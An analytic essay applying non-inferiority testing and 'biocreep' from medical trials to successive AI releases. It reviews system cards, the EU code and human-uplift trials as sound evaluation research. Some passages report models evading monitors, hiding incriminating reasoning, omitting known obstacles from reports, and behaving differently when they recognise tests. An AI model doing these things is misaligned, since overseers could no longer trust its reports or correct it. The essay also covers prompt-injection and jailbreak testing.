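Suppose the original model has a true harm rate of 2%, the margin is 1 percentage point, and each of the next ten releases is 0.5 points worse than the one before. Each release is within the margin, so it is correct to pass it. But the tenth has a harm rate of 7%, which is 3.5 times the original's. A relative margin has the same problem. If the margin is a ratio of 1.3 and each release is 1.14 times as harmful as the last, the tenth is about 3.7 times as harmful as the original.

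Sampling noise slows this decline a little. If a test has a 5% error rate and 80% power when the two models are equally risky, a candidate that is worse by half the margin passes only about 34% of the time, so the developer would need about three such candidates for each one that passes. With four times as many test items, the same candidate passes 80% of the time. More data therefore will not fix biocreep, which comes mostly from the choice of reference.

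### Has it happened in medicine?

*Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) warns that wide margins could let ineffective treatments onto the market after two or three generations of trials. In one example, the standard antibiotic cures 80% of patients, the margin is 15 percentage points, and the trial has 300 patients. A new drug that cures only 70% would pass about 18% of the time, although it leaves 30% of patients uncured instead of 20%. By the same calculation, a drug that cures 75% would pass more than half the time and could then become the standard for the next trial.

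In Fleming's most detailed real case, regulators may have prevented a decline. In a trial of antifungal drugs, voriconazole succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the existing drug, and the confidence interval allowed for a loss of up to 12 percentage points. FDA's advisers concluded in 2001 that the evidence was inadequate, but voriconazole would have passed with a margin of 15 points. Fleming also notes that FDA approved more than a dozen antibiotics for each of three common conditions, including sinusitis, after generations of non-inferiority trials. Some of these drugs may have no real benefit, but Fleming does not measure whether the later ones work less well than the earlier ones.

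Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated how often such a series leads to the approval of an ineffective drug. Each simulated history began with a placebo trial of an effective drug, followed by ten non-inferiority trials in which a new drug had to keep at least half of the existing drug's effect. When each drug's effect stayed constant, an ineffective drug was approved in less than 1% of histories in most settings, and in 6% in the worst setting. When the share of patients who could benefit from these drugs fell steadily from 95% to 45%, the highest rate rose to 16%. Larger trials reduced that rate only to about 10%.

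These results are less reassuring for AI than they look. The main simulations compared each new drug with the approved drug that had the best estimated effect, which might not be the latest one. The study also counted a drug as a failure only if it had almost no effect or did harm. A drug that had lost a third of the original benefit would not count as a failure, but an AI model whose safeguards had lost a third of their effect would be much more dangerous than its predecessor.

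The quality of the new drugs also mattered a great deal. Everson-Stewart and Emerson ran a version in which new drugs resembled whatever the current standard was, while the share of patients who could benefit kept falling. If the new drugs were on average as good as the standard and varied little, an ineffective one was approved in 0.2% of histories. If they were on average slightly worse, with event rates about 10% higher, this happened in 23% of histories. AI development resembles this version more than the others, because developers usually build a new model with much of the data and many of the methods used for the last one.

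Real trials show little sign of a general decline. *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* (Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues, 2010) pooled 175 comparisons from published trials. The average relative risk was 0.994, where a value above 1 would favour the standard treatment, and the 95% interval ran from 0.978 to 1.010. Even if each new treatment were worse by the ratio at the top of that interval, ten generations would raise the risk of a bad outcome by only about 10%. The typical margin allowed a relative risk of 1.31, so most new treatments did much better than their trials required.

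Published trials may be unusually favourable to new treatments, so Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, started from trial registers, which list trials whether or not their results are published. They found final results for 63 of 74 completed studies. The average effect slightly favoured the new treatments, and Beryl and Vach concluded that biocreep was "not imminent, at least on average". Treatments in one field could still be getting worse, because the average covers all of medicine. Neither study followed a chain of treatments from one generation to the next.

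Gladstone and Vach later examined whether margins contributed to this. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014) used the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials to simulate how often a treatment that passed would truly be worse than the standard. If 69% of the new treatments entering trials were worse, 52% of those that passed would be worse too, and if only half were worse, 36% of those that passed would be. Gladstone and Vach consider the second assumption more realistic, given the observed averages. Medicine seems to have avoided a general decline largely because the new treatments entering trials were already about as good as the old ones.

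Researchers still worry about biocreep. Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026) argue in *A victim of its own progress* that the risk is "not theoretical" for drugs that prevent migraine, where several similar products are already approved, but they don't measure a decline either. They propose basing margins at least partly on the original placebo trials, not only on the most recent comparison.

The same reasoning applies to the ten AI releases. If every candidate is exactly 0.5 points worse than the current model, the test can't select better ones, and the ten releases raise the harm rate by 5 points. But real candidates vary. Suppose they are on average 0.5 points worse, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Worse candidates fail the test more often, so those that pass are on average only about 0.12 points worse, and ten releases add about 1.2 points. If candidates are on average no riskier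 than the current model, those that pass are on average about 0.2 points safer. Whether harm accumulates therefore depends on whether training tends to raise or lower the harm rate. A developer under pressure to make each model refuse less may be raising it.

### Approving updates to medical software

The study closest to the AI case concerns software that makes diagnoses. In 2019, the FDA proposed letting companies update such software without a new review each time if they followed a procedure approved in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated several such procedures to see which would allow biocreep.

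They measured each version by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update from version f to version f′ is acceptable if

m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε for every measure k, and m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one.

Here m_k is the score on measure k, and the margin ε is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The rule is stricter than plain non-inferiority because the new version also has to improve on something.

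Even so, a series of acceptable updates can make the software worse on every measure. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable compared with the version just before it. Together they lower both measures by 1.25 points, so the final version is not acceptable compared with the original. An AI developer could produce the same pattern if one release raised the risk of fraud by more than it lowered the risk of cyberattacks, and the next did the same with the two risks swapped.

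Feng and colleagues compared six policies. The four simplest were to approve every update, to approve none, to test each update only against the last approved version, and to test each update only against the original. Both tests used a 5% error rate.

The other two policies required an update to be acceptable compared with *every* version approved so far, and they limited how many mistakes could accumulate. The simpler one counted an approval as bad if the update was unacceptable compared with at least one earlier approved version, and it kept the expected number of bad approvals to at most 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. Each new candidate used up part of this allowance, which became available again once the candidate's tests fell outside the window. The candidate was tested against the approved versions from oldest to newest, and testing stopped at the first failure, so every test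 could use the candidate's full share of the allowance.

The more flexible policy lets the company earn extra budget by showing that an approved version is better than the previous benchmark on every measure. Approval alone earns no budget, because otherwise a company could collect it by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

The table shows two of the simulations. In one, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, as in the example. In the other, the proposals improved at first and then alternately got worse and better. "Bad approvals" is the highest expected number in any window. Specificity was almost the same as sensitivity throughout.

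| Policy | Steady decline: updates approved | Steady decline: bad approvals | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: updates approved | Ups and downs: bad approvals | Ups and downs: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve none | 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 0 | 69.7% |
| Compare with last approved version | 8.9 | 1.18 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Compare with original | 1.2 | 0.06 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 6.30 | 74.9% |
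| Compare with all approved versions, limited budget | 1.0 | 0.00 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 0.00 | 79.9% |
| The same, with budget earned by benchmarks | 0.9 | 0.00 | 77.7% | 1.9 | 0.00 | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the last approved version led to biocreep in the first simulation, with a loss of about 7 points on both measures. In the second, it did slightly better than any other policy because it tested each update at a looser error rate than the policies with a limited budget, and so approved improvements more readily. Comparing only with the original prevented a slow decline, but once the software had improved well beyond the original, almost any later version could pass, so performance rose and fell with the proposed updates. Only the policies that compared each update with all approved versions worked well in both cases.

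Their main cost is delay. In a simulation where each proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures, all the policies that allowed updates finished with a sensitivity of about 80%. Averaged over the whole period, however, sensitivity was 75.3% with the limited budget, 77.1% when comparing only with the last version, and 79.0% when approving everything. (The article's text describes a 4-point difference between the final versions under two of the policies, but its table shows none.)

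An unlimited window would give the strongest protection, but the policy would never recover the budget it spends, so approvals would eventually stop. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with the automatic procedure handling updates in between. Each simulation had only 50 repetitions, so a reported rate of zero does not mean that bad approvals were impossible. The decline under the last-version policy is large enough that the small number of repetitions hardly matters there.

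### When the better model depends on the month

These guarantees assume that conditions stay the same, or at least that acceptable updates remain acceptable. Feng and colleagues also simulated a case in which this was false. Each proposed version was worse than the current one on average but temporarily better, and the policy sometimes approved it on that evidence. The software finished with a sensitivity of 63%, while the original, if unchanged, would have had 77% at that point.

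*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents a method designed for changing conditions. The method combines many approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. It can also make the software abstain and leave a case to a doctor, which counts as a known loss δ. If conditions change by no more than a known amount from one period to the next, the average risk stays below δ + ε, where ε is again a margin.

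This limits the software's absolute risk, so a chain of comparisons cannot loosen the limit. For an AI model, abstaining could mean refusing a request or passing it to an older model. But the method needs correct labels for a fresh random sample of cases in every period. A hospital can often find out later whether a patient was ill, but an AI developer seldom learns whether an answer helped someone commit a crime. The limit also applies only to the average over time. Several good months can offset a month with ten times the usual number of wrong diagnoses, so the method does not rule out a catastrophe in a single month.

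### Retries, checkpoints and reused prompts

Biocreep can happen even when every test result is correct, but developers who test many candidates will also get some incorrect results. A candidate that is worse by exactly the margin passes 5% of the time. If a developer tests 14 such candidates independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

A developer can make many attempts without meaning to game the test. Training produces a series of checkpoints, saved copies of the model at different stages, and the developer will prefer the one with the best results. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all 1 point riskier than the reference, and the test has 80% power at a 1-point margin. If their measurement errors are independent, the best-scoring checkpoint will look about 0.75 points safer than it is, and it will pass 64% of the time. In practice the errors are correlated,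 because the checkpoints resemble each other and answer the same prompts, so 20 checkpoints amount to fewer than 20 independent attempts.

The simplest remedy is to choose the checkpoint with one set of prompts and test it with another. The selected checkpoint then passes 5% of the time, as it should. If it fails and the developer submits another, the developer has to divide the 5% error rate among the attempts. Allowing 14 attempts at 0.36% each keeps the total at 5%, but each attempt then needs about twice as many test items as a single test at 5%.

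A failed test also shows the developer what to change. This helps make models safer, but if the developer trains the model on the test prompts, the test can stop measuring how often the model causes harm on other prompts. Suppose a candidate gives harmful outputs on 12 of 500 prompts, and the developer trains it to refuse those 12. When tested on the same 500 prompts again, it gives no harmful outputs, even if its harm rate on other prompts is still 2.4%.

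*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) describes procedures that let a developer keep using one test set while designing each new model in response to earlier results. The developer learns only whether each model passed, which limits the ways the test data can influence later models. If the developer makes up to ten attempts and stops at the first pass, every attempt after the first follows an unbroken run of failures, so only ten candidates are possible. Running each test at 0.5% then limits the total error to 5%.

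If the developer continues after a pass, each pass or fail result may send the work in a different direction, so ten tests allow 1,023 possible candidates. Dividing the 5% error rate equally among them requires about 3.6 times as many test items as a single test at 5%, compared with 1.9 times for ten fixed candidates. If the developer sees exact scores or the failed outputs, the number of possible candidates has no such small limit, and this correction no longer works. Few safety teams would accept only a pass or fail result, because they need to read the failures. They can read failures on one set of prompts and keep a second set hidden for the official test.

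### One error budget for many releases

Several papers from late 2026 extend this accounting to a long series of AI models or benchmarks. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) deals with benchmarks that change. It gives each benchmark version part of a total error budget and starts accumulating evidence afresh when a new version arrives. The method loses power just after each change, and each conclusion applies only to the benchmark version tested.

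This work relies on a statistical test that stays valid however often the tester checks the results. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes it as a betting game. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the null hypothesis each time a person labels another answer. If the null is true, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A tester who reaches 20 can therefore stop and reject the null at the 5% level. The paper uses such tests to decide whether an update has made a language model better or worse by more than a set tolerance, or neither, with as few human labels as possible.

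This lets a developer stop testing early when the answer is clear, but it covers only one candidate at a time. A developer who starts again with a full budget for each new candidate still has the problem with retries.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gives a way to test any number of updates to an AI system while keeping the chance of ever deploying a version whose false-alarm rate is above a fixed level below a single limit set at the start. The systems analyse data, for instance to decide whether two versions of a drug are equivalent. Before each update goes into use, a validator freezes it and runs it on newly simulated datasets in which the null hypothesis is true (in the drug example, that the two versions are not equivalent), so any positive finding is a false alarm. The update passes only if the upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is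 below the fixed level. The guarantee holds however the developer or the AI system comes up with the updates.

The method avoids biocreep because the required level never changes, and it avoids reusing data because simulated data are unlimited. An AI developer can also fix the required level but can't generate unlimited data, because nobody can simulate an endless supply of realistic attackers and correctly label the harm they would do.

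An error budget by itself does not prevent biocreep. In the series of ten releases, each one is truly within the margin of the last, so even an error-free test would approve all ten. The budget has to apply to a comparison with a fixed reference.

### Keeping an old model in the comparison

A developer can hold the standard constant by testing every new model against the original reference. In the same series, with a 1-point margin and 80% power at equal risk, the first release still passes 34% of the time. The second is 1 point worse than the original and passes 5% of the time. The third is 1.5 points worse and passes about 0.2% of the time.

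Comparing each release directly with the original model requires far less testing than tightening the margin for each step. To limit the total increase over ten releases to 1 point, the developer could give each release a margin of 0.1 points, but each test would then need about 100 times as many items. A direct comparison keeps the margin at 1 point and only requires running one more model on the same prompts. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* uses a similar idea to find out how far doctors can shorten a course of treatment. It tests all the durations in one trial, which avoids the biocreep that could occur if a series of trials made each shorter course the new standard.

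The developer also has to protect improvements, as the simulations of medical software showed. If the original model has a harm rate of 2% and a later release lowers it to 0.5%, a candidate at 2% would be no worse than the original but four times as harmful as the model people are using. For a single harm rate, the developer only needs to compare the candidate with the safest earlier release, since a candidate at most one point worse than that release is at most one point worse than any other. With several categories of harm, the safest release may be different in each. The developer should retest these releases rather than rely on their old scores, partly because luck probably helped produce the lowest old score.

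Adding an old model to the test does not fix an insensitive evaluation. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of the patients in each group of a clinical trial end up on the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The review warns that these errors can let progressively worse treatments through in consecutive trials. A grader that misses harmful outputs would similarly shrink the measured increase in risk at every release.

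Frontier AI models, the most capable ones, also break three assumptions on which the medical-software policies depend:

- **Fixed outcomes.** The policies measured the same two quantities throughout. Developers revise their definitions of harm and replace benchmarks that have become too easy. In Fleming's antifungal example, the same drug had a success rate of 49% in one trial and 30% in the next, partly because the trials defined persistent fever differently. A developer cannot add up the increases reported for successive releases if the tests measured different things.
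- **A stable population.** Users bring new tasks to a more capable model, and attackers change their methods in response to its safeguards. A candidate that looks safer than the original in the month of its release may look worse once people have learned how to attack it.
- **Fresh data.** The medical policies tested each version on newly collected patient data. Safety prompts are expensive to write and label, so developers reuse them, and later models may have seen them in training.

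New prompts solve part of the problem if the developer runs the candidate, the current model and the older reference model on all of them and uses the same definition of harm for all three. This works only while the older model can attempt the same tasks.

Eventually the developer will have to replace the old reference, and its replacement may be almost a full margin worse. If the margin is 1 point and the reference changes every two years, the harm rate could still rise by nearly 5 points in ten years. The increase would be slower than in a chain of monthly releases, but the developer would have to limit the total increase to stop it.

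## Do current release documents and rules meet the standard of a non-inferiority test?

Current release documents and rules mostly do not meet the standard of a non-inferiority test. System cards routinely compare a new model with an earlier one, sometimes using large tests that the developer has rerun on both models. But when a developer describes a new model as "similar" or "on par", it doesn't state a margin, so readers can't tell how much extra risk the developer would have accepted. The European Union's rules for such claims don't set a margin either.

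### OpenAI's two Astra models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, performed "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. The main outcome is the safe completion rate, the share of conversations in which neither the model's answer nor its actions break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI took the older models' scores from their latest versions and warns readers not to compare them with scores in earlier cards, because graders, policies and test sets have changed. This avoids most of the problems of relying on old scores.

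Some results are so one-sided that a margin hardly matters. In tests of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Even if OpenAI had run only 1,000 independent attacks on each model, the 90% interval for the change in the attack success rate would be about −4.6 to −2.5 percentage points, which is clear evidence of an improvement.

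A margin matters for results that are only "on par". In one set of image tests, Astra did worse than Sol on hateful content, and OpenAI describes the regression as "not statistically significant". That doesn't show the regression is small. With 200 prompts, a fall in safe responses from 98% to 96% would not be significant, yet the upper confidence limit for the increase in harmful responses would be 4.8 percentage points.

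The choice of prompts also favours the new model. OpenAI built its main benchmark around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it generated its fixed jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) by attacking earlier GPT models. Suppose a reference model and a candidate each fail on 200 of 10,000 prompts, and 100 of these prompts are the same. On a benchmark made of the reference's 200 failures, the reference has a harm rate of 100% and the candidate 50%, although they fail equally often on the full set. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores on the jailbreak prompts are expected. It also ran new attacks against Astra and used attackers that adapt to each answer, which should reduce this bias. It reports the adaptive results for different numbers of attempts, which shows how well each model resists a persistent attacker.

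In another comparison, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This would be good statistical evidence even if the flags were rare. If Sol had received only 10 flags and Astra 5, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the ratio of Astra's flags to Sol's would be about 1.2, below a margin of 1.3.

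The harder problem is that the monitoring may not be equally sensitive to both models. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when told to. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that included this instruction. If, hypothetically, a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if it misbehaved as often as Sol. The comparison therefore needs detection rates for both models, perhaps measured on misbehaviour planted by testers.

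OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which made GPT-6 Astra the reference. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the new card that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on "most" alignment evaluations but more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted the model's refusals in response. Under the rule that a candidate must pass in every category, a good average across evaluations could not offset these regressions, and the adjusted model would need a new test.

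GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, since the tests become more misleading as models improve. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test.

Some of the newer tests are also very small. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that one biology test in the card uses 21 unpublished experimental results. If each were scored as right or wrong, and two equally accurate models disagreed on 12% of them, the upper limit on the difference in their accuracy would be about 12 percentage points. OpenAI calls this test exploratory, which seems appropriate.

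### Judgements in words from Anthropic, differences from Google

Anthropic's comparisons rely more on judgement. Its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 puts the model's alignment risk at "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already judged to be very low. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and had "no new concerning alignment properties".

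The reference here is a more capable model from the same company, not Opus 4.8, which Opus 5 replaced. That choice makes sense for judging whether the release adds a danger the public doesn't already face. But the comparison doesn't show that users who switch from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 will face no more risk than before.

By September, Anthropic's assessment had changed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic judged alignment risk to be "low rather than very low" and described the harmlessness results as "mixed" compared with Mythos 5. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting increases that vaguer wording could have hidden. But readers can't tell whether a change from "very low" to "low" means that risk rose by 20% or tenfold. Several smaller increases could also fit within one label, as Sonnet 5's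 did, so verbal labels offer little protection against a gradual rise in risk over several releases.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its conclusion on misalignment with eight numbered claims. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, which the report bases partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models. Others concern covert capabilities and the chance that monitoring would prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. It is useful that critics can dispute each claim, but none of the claims provides an error rate for the comparison between two models.

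That limitation became more important in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Mythos 5.2 scored high for evaluation awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A high score means that the model internally represents the situation as a test and that this affects a real choice. The critique's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect of this awareness.

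Suppose, as a worst case, that each model behaves harmlessly whenever it recognises a test, and that these percentages apply to the safety evaluations too. The evaluations would then show 65% of the old model's harm rate and 57% of the new one's. If the measured rates were equal, the new model's true rate would be about 14% higher, so a developer with a relative margin of 1.3 would have to tighten it to 1.14 when comparing measured rates. The true effect could be much smaller, and Anthropic could estimate it by suppressing the internal signs of recognition and testing how the models behave.

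Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports automated content-safety results as changes from Gemini 3 Pro. A reader needs to know the size of the test to calculate an upper limit on how much worse the new model could be.

The table summarises the main OpenAI and Anthropic claims. None comes with a non-inferiority margin. Singh also found no margin for any of the 16 claims about compressed models.

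| Claim | Reference model | Basis | Size or uncertainty given with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra refuses more of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | measurement | 95% intervals |
| GPT-6 Astra receives about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | measurement | more than 54,000 tasks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra is similar on most alignment evaluations | GPT-6 Astra | measurements summarised in words | none in the summary |
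| Sonnet 5 has very low alignment risk, though higher than before | earlier Sonnet models | judgement | none in the summary |
| Opus 5 has no new concerning alignment properties | Fable 5 | judgement | none in the summary |
| Mythos 5.1 has mixed harmlessness results | Mythos 5 | measurements summarised in words | none in the summary |

### What an outside tester found

The best check of assay sensitivity for GPT-6.2 Astra came from outside OpenAI. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards and one with only the external safety classifiers turned off. In one benchmark, an AI agent tries to evade the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA.

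With all safeguards on, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request in this benchmark, so a comparison of finished products would have shown no decline in refusals. With the classifiers off, the first version that SecureBio received refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused 100%. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

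The version without biological safeguards refused nothing, so it served as a positive control and allowed a comparison of ability without refusals. It scored 69.8% on the screening task, compared with 72.8% for the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than its predecessor on two versions of a virology test. On the other knowledge tests, it scored higher on some and lower on others.

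The classifiers were on in every production version, so SecureBio's finding doesn't mean the public faced this loss of safeguards. But someone might bypass a classifier, and a developer may switch it off for approved customers. If a developer relies on several layers of protection, a claim that its new model is no riskier should therefore cover each layer separately.

### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU code

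The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to fulfil them. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets conditions for treating a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model's benchmark scores must all be lower than or equal to the reference's "within a negligible margin of error". The provision gives no number for "negligible" and sets no confidence level or required statistical power.

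The wording treats a lower score as safer, so it suits tests of dangerous ability but not tests of refusal. Its "margin of error" could also mean either the uncertainty of a measurement, which is the normal meaning, or the largest acceptable increase in the score, and these two readings are nearly opposite.

On one reading, the uncertainty itself must be negligible. If negligible means 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, and the two models' scores differ on 12% of questions, the developer needs about 4,600 questions. On the other reading, the developer may ignore any excess within the uncertainty. A candidate that scored 5 points higher than the earlier model would then qualify on a test of 100 questions, where the uncertainty is 6.8 points, but not on a test of 10,000, where it is 0.7 points. The second reading therefore makes it easier to qualify with a smaller test, as the ordinary test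 for a difference does.

Because the condition applies to "all" benchmarks, which models qualify effectively depends on the undefined allowance for error. If two equally able models take ten independent benchmarks, the new one will score no higher on all ten only about once in 1,000 times, ignoring ties, so almost no model would qualify without some allowance. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's three-point gain in virology might or might not count as more than "negligible", because chance variation of about 5.5 points either way would be normal on a single run of 300 questions.

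The status spares a developer a good deal of work. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code requires independent external evaluators unless the model qualifies or the developer can't find any after reasonable efforts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer of a qualifying model also doesn't have to publish summaries. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of model together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little more to do for them.

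The provision is easiest to justify in that example, because the reference model has had a full assessment and the candidates are weaker versions of it. The exemption is more worrying when the candidate is a successor. The code also requires that the developer know of no differences between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk, but it took an external test, of the kind a qualifying model may skip, to reveal the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra. There is no sign that OpenAI sought the exemption for that model.

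Developers were already comparing models this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, described relative capability assessments in April 2025, three months before the final code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has since published an example safety framework that developers can adapt (METR, 2025). The framework draws mainly on the code and includes a section on similarly safe or safer models. Developers who adopt it could use that section to state the margin, error rate and power that the code does not specify.

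### Trials with human participants

Developers have cited human-uplift trials, in which the comparison group usually has only the internet, as evidence that a model adds little risk. A claim of "no uplift" needs a margin for the same reason that a claim of "no riskier" does.

The early trials had too few participants to establish much. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. But if scores within each group had a standard deviation of 2 points, the upper confidence limit for the experts' gain would be about 1.8 points, so the result does not show that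 GPT-4 had no effect.

RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported on 12 teams that planned a simulated attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Plans made with and without a model did not differ significantly in viability, but with so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

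Later trials are larger or use more sensitive outcomes. A mid-2025 laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues assigned 77 novices to AI help and 76 to the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 5 points by either the textbook or the score method. The trial therefore ruled out a rise from 6.6% to much more than 12%, but not to 10%. The upper limit on the ratio of the two rates is about 2.3, so the trial did not rule out a doubling.

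The result for the cell-culture step of the workflow was less reassuring. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the upper limit for that increase is about 26 percentage points. When Hong, Kleinman and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

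*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), so the trial could not support a claim of low uplift at any sensible margin.

None of these trials directly tests whether a new model is riskier than the last one, because that requires a separate group for each model. Anthropic ran such a trial for its May 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. The internet-only group served as the equivalent of a placebo group, and the large differences show that the trial could detect substantial uplift.

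But each group had only about eight to ten people. With ten people per group and a standard deviation of 13 points within groups, a trial could not rule out an increase of about 10 points even if the two models had identical average scores. Trials of this size can reveal a large increase in risk, but they can seldom rule out a moderate one.

### The case for a looser standard

One reason for developers not to run a formal non-inferiority test is that it takes too long. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. A developer on such a schedule can't wait for a new trial with hundreds of people. It would have to run the trial between releases, and the result would be evidence about a model it will soon replace.

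This argument is much weaker for automated evaluations. A comparison with a 2-point margin often needs only a few thousand prompts, and developers already run many of their tests on both models. Setting a margin adds no computing time, and developers can reuse it for several releases. Human grading takes longer, but developers need some of it anyway to check whether their automated graders work.

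Another argument is that no single test should decide a release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers look for misbehaviour, and explains the limitations of each. If each approach had a 30% chance of missing a riskier model, and the misses were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. That would be a strong reason to prefer several imperfect methods to one very precise test.

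The misses are probably not independent, though. If there is a 20% chance that the model hides its behaviour from all three approaches, the chance that all three miss is about 22%. A developer with several kinds of evidence can also more easily emphasise the favourable ones, unless it has decided beforehand how to treat a conflict. A non-inferiority test can be one part of a wider assessment, with a rule that a failed test delays the release until the developer has explained or fixed the failure.

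The lack of an agreed margin is the hardest objection to answer. In a November 2025 risk report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats "highly uncertain" because there are few historical data. Nobody can derive a precise margin from such estimates. But a developer that releases a model has accepted some increase in risk, even if it hasn't said how much. FDA's limits of 1.8 and 1.3 for diabetes drugs were also judgements, and companies could still plan trials around them. A developer that can't defend any margin can at least publish the upper confidence limit, so that readers can apply their own margin.

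A developer's choices about how to run a test can also bias the result. On the page announcing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI notes that the scores are the maximum at any effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons. Taking the maximum is cautious when the test measures a dangerous ability, but it overstates safety when a higher score means safer behavior, as does picking the best-scoring checkpoint. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

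### What a report should contain

A reader could check a "no riskier" claim with a few pages of additional information, and most of it would not reveal the dangerous prompts themselves. The report would need to give:

- the exact versions of the candidate and the reference, the dates on which both ran, and which safeguards, tools and effort settings were on
- the definition of a harmful output, the number of attempts per request, and the treatment of refusals and unreadable answers
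- how the developer chose the prompts, including whether it selected them because the reference failed on them and whether either model had trained on them
- the number of prompts, the number of separate requests behind them, and the number of runs per prompt
- for each category of harm, how many prompts produced a harmful output from both models, only the candidate, only the reference, or neither
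- the margin for each category, the reason for it, whether it is a difference or a ratio, and where the developer recorded it before testing
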